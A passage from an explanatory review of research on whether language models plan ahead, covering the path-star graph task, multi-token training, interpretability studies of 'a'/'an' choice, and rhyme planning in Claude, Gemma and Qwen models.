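Only the first step requires knowing where the path is going. For every other step, the network can copy the node at the far end of one edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintentional cues. Networks learn this lookup quickly. Once they have, the losses on 9 and 5 are close to zero, so those tokens produce almost no gradient that could help the network learn to trace a route.

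That leaves only the first step to learn from, and learning from it is hard because tracing back two of the three edges correctly gives no better a guess than tracing none. Gradient descent therefore has no partial success to build on. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the network can only try combinations of operations. Five steps with ten candidate operations each would give 100,000 combinations.

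They trained models on 200,000 maps with randomly numbered nodes and tested them on new maps of the same shape. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On most shapes, all three fitted the training maps perfectly but did no better on new ones than guessing an arm. The table shows the share of paths GPT-2 Large got completely right under three kinds of training.

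| Map | Ordinary | Whole path at once | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To check for the copying shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step and let the model continue. On maps with up to ten arms, the models followed the arm it started to the end at least 95% of the time, whether or not that arm led to the goal. Removing the later, easier tokens from training didn't make the first step easier to learn. GPT-2 Large, trained to predict only the first step, got 50.2% on maps with two arms, about what guessing would give.

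Keeping the later tokens but making them harder to copy did help. In the "whole path at once" condition, dummy tokens replace the true path in the input, so the model has to predict 3, 9 and 5 from the map alone. The 9 is one step back from the goal, and the 3 is two steps back. Accuracy rose on the later nodes first, as one would expect if the network learned to work backwards. But the method was unreliable. GPT-2 Large failed on the longest paths and on maps with 20 arms, the small transformer succeeded only on the simplest map, and Mamba never succeeded.

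### Putting the goal first

The last column of the table shows the results of a simpler change, in which Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the path in the training data so that the model wrote 5, 9, 3, 7. Every step is then a single lookup, and ordinary next-token training works almost perfectly. The small transformer and Mamba also learned the reversed task, except when there were 20 arms.

The chain rule works for any order of tokens, so both orders describe the same distribution, but the distribution is harder to learn in one order than in the other. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) explains the path-star failure by this difference and studies a training objective that does not commit to one order. Thankaraj and colleagues (2025) propose reordering the input tokens, an idea that Rofin and colleagues trace to the same concern about shortcuts.

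Reordering a text requires knowing which part is the goal. On a map the goal is the last node, but in a novel it could be a revelation in chapter 20 that explains an odd remark in chapter 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a story in which Bob turns against his friend Alex, and later turns out to have been a double agent working for Alex's side. During training, a model can predict the explanation from the betrayal, which is already in the input. They suspect it would therefore never learn to plan a betrayal around its explanation, and would write arbitrary twists and contrived resolutions. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

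### Can ordinary training learn the task after all?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that models fail the task for a narrower reason. Small transformers trained from scratch failed the basic task, even with nine-node maps and an endless supply of new examples. But several minor changes made it learnable on small maps, and most of them kept teacher forcing and next-token prediction. The changes included blanking out or replacing some of the true path in the input, and training on maps of different sizes.

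A third change was to name a random node on the correct arm as the goal during training. In our example, the goal would sometimes be 3, sometimes 9 and sometimes 5. If the goal is 3, the first step is the goal itself. To find the first step, the network has to trace back one edge if the goal is 9 and two edges if it is 5. The training data therefore contain problems that range from easy to hard in small steps. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because it leaves out these easier versions, and that preventing the copying shortcut is not essential. With a random goal, for example, the network can still copy every node after the first.

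This weakens the claim that next-token training is at fault in general, but it doesn't show that such training reliably produces lookahead. All of Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the maps grew. When he tried the random-goal method with a fixed training set and 100 possible node names, as in the original experiments, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

He also doubts that the task tests planning. In one experiment, models had to write out the first and last node of every arm before giving the path, which required tracing the arms but not choosing between them. The models learned to list the first nodes, or the last ones, but usually failed to match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. If models fail because they can't trace an arm, the task is weaker evidence about whether they can choose an early word to suit a later one.

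Each path-star prompt contains a new map, so the model can't have stored it in its weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) contrasts this with path-finding on a map that the model memorised in training. *ALPINE* (2024) studies path-finding on a single fixed map. Each training example gives a start, a target and a path between them, and the model is tested on new pairs of start and target.

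This kind of path-finding can need much less lookahead. Suppose the training data include the path 1, 3 for the target 3, and the path 8, 3, 6 for the target 6. The model then has to find a path from 1 to 6, a pair it has never seen, and node 1 has edges to both 2 and 3. Training has already raised the probability of 3 in two situations, after 1 and when the target is 6. A network that combines the two will choose 3, and then 6. It picks an early token that suits a later one without tracing the route, because it learned the relevant facts directly from the training paths. Much ordinary writing may be closer to this than to path-star. For example, when a model writes a customer's letter, the first sentence suits the later refund request partly because the training data included thousands of letters that paired such sentences with such requests.

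### Training on several tokens at once

The training objective could also reward preparation directly. In multi-token prediction, the network has extra outputs that predict the second, third and fourth tokens ahead from the same activation, and training minimizes their losses too. At "days", the model would have to predict "so" and "I" as well as the comma. This rewards preparation even if no later position reads the activation. The model can still generate text one token at a time, ignoring the extra outputs.

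On path-star, this removes the shortcut for the same reason the dummy tokens did. At 7, the network must predict 9 before the input contains 3. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) again found that next-token training failed on star-shaped maps and multi-token training succeeded. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state along with the next token, and these networks solved close to 100% of the path-star maps in its tests.

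Results on ordinary language are less clear. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* also compared three methods with extra losses on later tokens, and all three made next-token prediction significantly worse. *LightMTP* (2026) measured the trade-off with linear probes on the last layer, dividing the drop in next-token quality by the gain in predicting later tokens. This ratio was about a hundred times higher for two existing methods than for the best version of *LightMTP*'s own method. Even so, at the size it tested, further gains in predicting later tokens eventually made next-token prediction worse.

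*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports better results, using models with roughly 340 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller multi-token models were competitive with ordinary ones on standard language tests. The paper's own method, which trains the network only to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, beat both ordinary and multi-token training on most tasks. Predicting the exact later words may be too hard, since even a perfect model often can't predict the fourth upcoming word with certainty.

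If next-token training produced almost no preparation, adding these losses should greatly change a network's internal states. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in transformers of the same design, using an artificial grammar, a path-finding task and natural text. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. This avoids training a probe to look for a particular answer.

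How far ahead the models' activations carried information depended more on the task than on the training objective. When a task required looking far ahead, activations from before the first output token carried information about tokens well beyond the next one, even after ordinary next-token training. In the grammar, where local rules mattered most, the information was concentrated near the next token. Multi-token training made the models only modestly less short-sighted. But mutual information cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs or show that the model uses the information. The scores are also relative to the highest value within each analysis, so they don't measure the absolute amount of preparation.

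### From small maps to large models

Path-star refutes the general claim that next-token training will find a solution whenever the network has the right objective, enough capacity and an easy solution available. The proof by Blondel and colleagues allows for such failures. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* describes the task as a "minimal textbook adversarial example" for next-token learning. Adversarial examples are chosen because a method fails on them, so they don't tell us how often it fails elsewhere.

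Several things should make such failures rarer in a large language model. Its training text contains both short and long problems, a mix that Frydenlund found small networks needed. The meanings of words also hint at what is coming, whereas a node's number gives no clue about the next node. Many texts also contain more than one decisive choice. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* uses a binary tree in which every node along the path branches, so a model can no longer determine each step by copying along a single edge.

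However, Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation does not depend on network size. It could apply wherever earlier text makes a later token easy to predict and the model cannot learn the connection between them from anything else in the data. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 Large, and they acknowledge that a bigger model might have learned path-finding from worked examples in its pretraining text. If so, its success on path-star would be weak evidence that it can plan on unfamiliar problems.

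Written-out reasoning complicates the comparison further, because a model can write the path in reverse before it answers, as in "5 comes from 9, and 9 comes from 3". Each step is then a single lookup, and the model can copy the hard first token of its answer from what it has already written. Frydenlund's small networks learned to do this easily when the training data included the reversed path. They did not learn to reverse the path on their own when the data let them list the nodes of the arm in any order.

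## Does a model settle on a noun before it chooses "a" or "an"?

The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that will probably be "accountant". If the person baked bread, the article would be "a", for "baker". This is about the simplest case in which an early word depends on a later one. A model that picks the right article may have represented the noun first, or it may have learned which descriptions tend to come before "an" without representing any noun.

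An early study, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, examined how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an". The prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree, then ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When "lemon" replaced "apple", the model favoured "a". Copying a single neuron's activation from the "apple" run into the "lemon" run undid half of the change in the two articles' scores. That neuron does little except raise the score of "an", so the result shows how the model carries out the choice but not what the choice depends on. The prompt also already contained the word "apple", so the model did not have to come up with a noun.

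On about 10 million tokens of text, GPT-2 Large ranked "an" as the most likely next token only 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times. Even a perfect model would show some gap, because "an" sometimes occurs where another word was more likely. But a model can also get most articles right by defaulting to "a", which is much more common.

### Why a readable noun is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen use prompts that describe a noun without naming it. They say a model plans "accountant" only if its representation of that word causes it to write "an" now (backward planning) and "accountant" later (forward planning). They require causal evidence because a probe can also succeed on a model that doesn't plan, such as the one that only counts in twos.

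They also found that a probe can read information from real models that has little effect on what the models write. Dong and colleagues had earlier treated a successful probe as evidence of planning. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe could often tell from the activations at the end of the prompt which of four animals the model would write about. They then replaced those activations, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually its choice of animal didn't change.

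The model could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so it may have inferred the same animal again from there. Even so, the information the probe found had little effect on the output. The sentences also did little to lead up to a particular animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals are small and curious.

### Articles and model size

For the main experiment, Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of 108 professions and 350 objects with help from another model. Each prompt started with a finished example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", so that an article would be the natural next word.

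Of the 458 nouns, 353 take "a", so a model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore measured recall separately for each article, which is how often the model ranked that article first when the noun required it. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 at every model size, while recall of "an" went from zero in the two smallest models to above 0.8 in the largest.

The smaller models often had the right noun available. When the researchers supplied the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters wrote the intended noun more than 80% of the time, and even the smallest did so fairly often. A model could therefore write "a" after the description of an accountant, but still write "accountant" if the researchers supplied "an".

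Hanna and Ameisen then traced a feature circuit for each prompt. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting and accountants are active at "is", before the model writes either of the next two words. These activate features that raise the score of "an" and others that raise the scores of tokens such as "acc". The noun features simply represent the word, so they don't seem to be specific to planning.

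The researchers tested these circuits by changing the noun features directly. They identified these features automatically, counting a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the score of the intended noun or responded to texts containing it. They set these features to zero on prompts that a model had got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it had got wrong.

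Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Both changes had almost no effect on prompts that needed "a". As a control, the researchers did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen features. Zeroing those occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them did not help.

The evidence for planning therefore comes almost entirely from "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the noun features matter most when they have to override the model's tendency to write "a", the more common article. When the model writes "a teacher", it may be using "a" by default. Even for "an", the noun features carried only a small part of the total influence on the output. Much of the rest probably made the model likely to write an article at all.

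The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had what Hanna and Ameisen call nascent mechanisms.

| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Planning features active on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Zero | Few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Intermediate, rising with size | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Many, with slightly fewer when the model is wrong |

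Multiplying the features by five also worked in the two middle models. These models therefore already had the connection from the noun to "an", and at least part of the problem was that they had not activated the noun strongly enough. This would explain why the ability grows gradually with model size. The ability does not seem to depend on post-training, since the base versions of these models did slightly better on the articles.

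### Verbs, Spanish nouns and Chinese measure words

The second task replaces the noun with a number. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is", because the next token will be "1". Hanna and Ameisen generated 360 such prompts from pairs of numbers between 1 and 9. All the models could produce "are", but the two smallest failed on "is", the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and the two largest were always right.

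Even the smallest models could do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the verb, these models nearly always gave the correct number, even if the verb was wrong, which led to sentences like "there are 1 dog". But they did not use the number to choose the verb. In the larger models, features for "1" activated features that raised the probability of "is". Zeroing or multiplying the number features changed the probability of the verb, again only for the less common form. Features for numbers above 3 were rarer, either because the models represent small numbers in a special way or because the transcoders missed the features for larger ones.

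Spanish gave much weaker results. The models had to complete descriptions of 411 nouns with "el" or "la", depending on the noun's gender. For example, a sea animal with eight tentacles is "el pulpo", the octopus. Recall of "la" improved with model size but never rose above 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect. Few of these features were active, and the active ones mostly responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese. A model that works back from a noun to its article in English may not do so in Spanish.

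Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and different nouns take different ones. The researchers wrote ten sentences on subjects such as four horses or twelve paintings, and stopped each one just before the measure word. They then suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and added the features for another sentence's noun. In the best case, the model switched to the other noun's measure word 52% of the time, compared with about 20% in the smallest model. Ten sentences is a very small sample, but choosing among Chinese measure words is a harder test than choosing between "a" and "an".

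### Could a simpler mechanism produce "an"?

The "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, and the direction for "accountant" might happen to overlap with the one for "an". If something else made both articles likely, this overlap would be enough to produce the right one. The noun would still cause the article, so the two conditions would literally be met, but the cause would be little more than an association between two words.

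To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the model's other features fixed, which left only the noun features' direct effect. Zeroing them then did less harm, and multiplying them made the correct article less likely about as often as more likely. Most of the useful influence therefore goes through intermediate features, such as those for "an". For Chinese measure words, the direct effect was about half the size of the full effect, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

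The researchers also amplified the noun features while the models continued ordinary children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen take this as further evidence against a direct link. It also shows that the backward step depends on the setting. An active noun feature leads to "an" when an article is already due, but it doesn't make the model build a phrase with an article.

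The model may instead store "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word that takes up several tokens. Starting a long word correctly wouldn't require planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models behave the same way with "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog" is much less plausible as a stored unit. The results with the wrong article also count against this explanation, because the best models still wrote a noun such as "accountant" after "a" in 30 to 40% of cases, even though the stored unit would start with "an".

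### Tests on other models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test without transcoders on 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions that suggested particular answers, such as "an eye" or "a heart". They averaged a model's activations near the end of the questions for each noun, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. Adding this direction at one token of a question that suggested "an eye" made "heart" and "a" more common in the answers, and "an" less common. The articles shifted as expected in all 23 models.

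Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning begins at about 1 billion parameters, whereas Qwen-3 models of that size always chose "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment. These results may be compatible, because an article can become more frequent without becoming the model's first choice. But the steering direction is less specific than a noun feature, because it contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of questions, which could include a signal for the article itself. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other noun produced it much less often than questions that suggested it did.

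A smaller experiment by the same researchers addresses this problem more directly. They asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and began the answer with "Now there". A model might choose the verb without representing the number, then pick a number to fit the verb. For the keys question, steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have affected the number in some way other than through the verb.

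Steering worked unusually well on that question. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, it changed the verb in only about 9% of cases, and the number equally rarely. Where the answer was 1, it changed the verb in 53% of cases but never the number, which looks more like a direct change to the verb than a change of plan.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a different standard for planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A feature must point to a specific later token. Suppressing the feature must change the next token, remove the later token from the output, and change at least one token between the two. Strictly applied, this standard rules out "an accountant", because no token comes between the article and the noun. If the later token already appears in the prompt, or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense, they classify the case as "can't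 say". GPT-2's apple would be one of these cases.

They applied the standard to 60 programming tasks that Gemma 2 2B could solve, and reached a conclusion on only 24 of them. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second value, which is item 1 in Python. After "sorted(marks", it wrote a comma, which left room for an instruction containing "1", much as "an" leaves room for "accountant". When the researchers suppressed features that pointed to "1", the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".

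The earliest of these features was at the word "sorted" in the first layer, where the model has done very little computation. It might represent something broader about sorting and favour "1" only incidentally. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features meet their conditions even though most of the tokens those features favour are unrelated to the task.

### A plan or an accurate prediction?

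Suppose that, after our description, 60% of writers would put "accountant", 15% "auditor", 20% "bookkeeper" and 5% "treasurer", each with an article. The correct probability of "an" is then 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. A good way to calculate it is to estimate the probability of each noun and add up the probabilities of the nouns that begin with a vowel sound. A network that does this will have noun representations that cause it to write both the article and the noun. Hanna and Ameisen called their definition "stringent" in an earlier workshop version of the paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, but a model could meet it just by predicting well.

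The statistics of the text can't show whether a model settles on the noun first, because the link between the two words is symmetrical. Knowing that the noun is "accountant" raises the probability of "an" from 0.75 to 1, a factor of 1.33. Knowing that the article is "an" raises the probability of "accountant" from 0.6 to 0.8, the same factor. *Back to the Future* (2025), a study of how people produce sentences, uses the logarithm of this factor to measure planning. It notes that the measure fits both a speaker who has already planned the later words and one who tries out possible continuations before choosing the next word.

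Psychologists have also used "a" and "an" to study human readers, and they call the effect prediction. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* describes the best-known experiment, in which people read "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" followed by "a kite" or the less expected "an airplane". The N400, an electrical brain response that is stronger for unexpected words, varied with how expected the article was, before the noun appeared. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* reports that a repeat of the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people confirmed the effect for nouns but not for articles. Researchers still disagree about whether differences in method explain this.

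We wouldn't say that these readers were planning the sentence, since someone else had written it. A language model calculates its probabilities the same way whether the preceding text is its own or another writer's, so it could seem arbitrary to call the calculation a plan only when the model is writing.

But a writer's expectations, unlike a reader's, affect what gets written. When a model generates text, its representation of "accountant" helps produce both "an" and "accountant", and replacing that representation can change both words. *Axes of planning in LLMs* distinguishes storing information that may be useful later from changing the present output to meet a later constraint. Choosing "an" to suit a noun is an example of the second. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) think language models probably plan in an implicit way that includes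 some evaluation of the consequences of what they write. The experiments on "a" and "an" support only a small part of this claim, because the only consequence involved is whether the next two words fit together.

It is harder to show that a model has settled on the noun. The network computes its probabilities without any randomness, and the random draw happens only afterwards. In our example, a model that correctly gives "an" 0.75 has to allow for the bookkeepers and treasurers too, so it can't have settled on "accountant". Predicting a noun and settling on it look the same only when one noun is nearly certain, and Hanna and Ameisen wrote their descriptions to suggest one particular noun.

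When the researchers supplied "is" although several dogs were left, the Qwen-3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tended to write "1", changing the number to suit the verb. The small models kept the correct number, but they had failed to choose a verb to match it. Keeping the answer after a wrong verb is therefore a poor sign of planning in this task, even though we might expect it of a model committed to its answer. We would expect a good predictor to change the number, since "is" in a human text is strong evidence that the number is 1. A person who had started the sentence wrongly might also change the rest to keep it grammatical.

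In the larger Qwen-3 models, the score of "an" depends partly on a noun that the model represents, which is multi-level evaluation over a distance of two tokens. Training would produce such a mechanism because it makes predictions more accurate, so the two readings are less opposed than they seem. But these experiments give no evidence that the model prefers "accountant" for any reason other than that it is the likely word given the description.

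## Does a model pick the rhyme before it writes the line?

An article comes just before its noun phrase, but a rhyme comes at the end of a line, and several other words have to lead up to it. A model could write a sensible line word by word and look for a rhyme only when the line is nearly over, which researchers call improvisation. Or it could plan over perhaps eight tokens, representing a rhyming word before it starts the line and choosing the earlier words to suit it. We can't tell from a finished poem which happened, because a model with a large vocabulary can usually find a rhyme by improvising.

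### The carrot couplet

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

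The researchers, who work at Anthropic, expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the end of the line to raise the score of "rabbit". To check, they traced a feature circuit back from that word, using a transcoder with 30 million features. An important part of the circuit was at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features at "it" activated features for the rhyme sound, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

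The "rabbit" features might have been active only because carrots and rabbits often occur together. "Habit" has no such connection with carrots, which suggests that the rhyme activated its features.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". It kept the rhyme sound but changed the words leading up to it. A circuit for the word "like" helps explain the change. In that circuit, the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". The representation of the last word therefore helped determine a word near the middle of the line, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

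Lindsey and colleagues also tried intervening at other tokens in the prompt. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word only when they intervened at the line break.

They then injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model's second line ended in "night" without injection. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected feature overrode the rhyme.

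The 70% figure is based only on how the lines ended, not on how well they led up to the last word. In the sample, "Upon the meadow's verdant green" leads up to "green" well, but "who tried to be helpful and green" hardly does. One of the lines presented as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features, or the model doesn't always plan. They say their circuits gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successful cases. The study is good evidence that a model can plan a rhyme, but weak evidence about how often it does. Haiku had also been through post-training, so we can't tell whether next-token training alone would have produced the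 plan. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Haiku, because its weights are private.

Anthropic researchers have since tried the same couplet on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description for the line break suggested that the couplet would end in "rabbit". The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered Opus at the line break with the difference between them. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one line read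 "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also changed the poem's subject as well as its rhyme, so it is a less precise test than switching from "rabbit" to "habit". The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus may have seen it in training.

### Looking back for the rhyme

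Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in the Qwen-3 models they had used to study "a" and "an". They had Qwen-3 32B write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines, so the tested models were unlikely to have memorised the poems. The largest model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% if only the vowel had to match, as in "craze" and "page".

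Most of the circuits in the larger models use a simpler method than Haiku's. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It started the line with little planning. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brought features for the sound of "stayed" into the second line. The sound features remained active until the model wrote "laid", and then other features made it end the line.

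A model can rhyme this way without choosing a word in advance or preparing anything at the line break, because "stayed" remains in the text and the model can attend to it from any later position.

The sound of the first rhyme could still affect the whole second line. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added strongly amplified ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40% of the second lines then had the new rhyme, a large effect given that these models rhyme only about 60% of the time without steering.

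They count this as forward planning because a representation at the end of the first line causes a later rhyme. But "stayed" has that sound whether or not the model plans anything. Changing the sound features is much like changing the word the model will look back at, so the result doesn't show that the model had already picked a rhyming word.

The steered lines also differed from the original ones before the last word. To check whether these differences helped set up the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both versions of a line and had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered version had set up that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when completing that version, but it did so equally often with both. When they gave the model the steered version without steering, it ended the line with the original rhyme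 in nearly 60% of cases.

In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to prepare for a particular word. A feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in children's stories, as they had with the noun features, the models often wrote the chosen word. The larger ones sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit it, such as "had a recurring dream". Few outputs contained the word, adapted the words before it and still made sense, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the steering. Even when the steering worked, the planning covered only a short phrase, so it was closer to choosing "an" for "accountant" than to writing a line towards "rabbit".

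### Do the words before the rhyme lead up to it?

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion from rhyming tests on their 23 open models, which include Qwen-3 models. They used ten rhyme families (groups of words that rhyme with each other) and 105 first lines for each family. To steer a model from one family to another, they applied the same method as for nouns to one token at the end of the first line.

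Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They then deleted the first line and the last word, leaving "Soaring above bathed in a golden", with no sign that the text came from a couplet, and had the model supply an ending. If the model still tends to choose a word that rhymes with "night", the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. All 23 models completed unsteered lines with the original rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines were completed with the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines were with the original.

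The two tests measure different things, which could explain why this result seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's. In their main comparison, the first line was still there and the model was still being steered towards the new rhyme. The steering could determine the last word even if the preceding words didn't help, and it could hide a modest contribution from them. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only the preceding words could favour the rhyme. This makes their test more sensitive to small adaptations in those words.

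The test is less informative about how those adaptations come about. Lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" probably share some subject matter as well as a sound. The steering direction could therefore make the model write about light, and a line about light might well end with that word. Passing the test also doesn't require much planning. A model that chose "light" just before writing "golden" would pass, even if it had written the line up to that point without planning for any rhyming word.

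The closer analysis of Gemma 2 9B also suggests that much of the planning happens late. Each layer divides its attention among several units called heads, which can each draw on different earlier tokens. Maar and colleagues found two heads that attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They examined four couplets at a point where steering changed the likely next word. Giving only these two heads their activations from the steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the change in the scores. The heads attend to these two tokens throughout the second line, but they usually affect the model's predictions only near its end.

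### Moving the rhyme to the line break

A model has to represent the last word of the first line to read it, so finding the rhyme sound there is weak evidence of planning. The line break has no sound of its own, so if changing the activation there changes the rhyme in the second line, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position.

Steering at the last word worked in all the models Maar and colleagues tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The line-break effect appeared in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of these models, so Gemma doesn't need post-training to use the line break this way.

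The researchers also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It was active at the last word of the first line and at the line break after it, but not at the end of the second line, where no further rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at line breaks.

Ma and Rui examined the line break in more detail, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted this word much better from the line break than from the next few tokens. On ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

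To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui wrote pairs of first lines that ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". One line that did was "and hoped that someone would appear".

In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activation at the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, the 33rd of 62. Changing the last word's activation also changed the rhyme in the early layers, but this effect largely disappeared around layer 30, as the line break's effect grew. After that, the rhyme depended mainly on the activation at the line break. The exact rate is uncertain because the experiment had only five pairs of lines, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

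No other model showed this shift. The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui changed a token's activations in every layer at once.

| Model | Last word changed | Line break changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

A probe could predict the rhyme from the activation at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but changing that activation had almost no effect on the rhyme. These models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

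To see how rhyme information moves in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. Changing any single head had no measurable effect. But changing what the top five heads carried from the last word to the line break gave the new rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Changing five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

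The model can also rhyme without this route. Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word, to the line break, or to both. It still rhymed well when either one was blocked, and failed only when both were.

The shift shows where Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme, but the model might store only a sound there. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so when "dread" replaced "doom", a line ending in "bed" counted. Their prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which left the model less room to prepare for a particular word.

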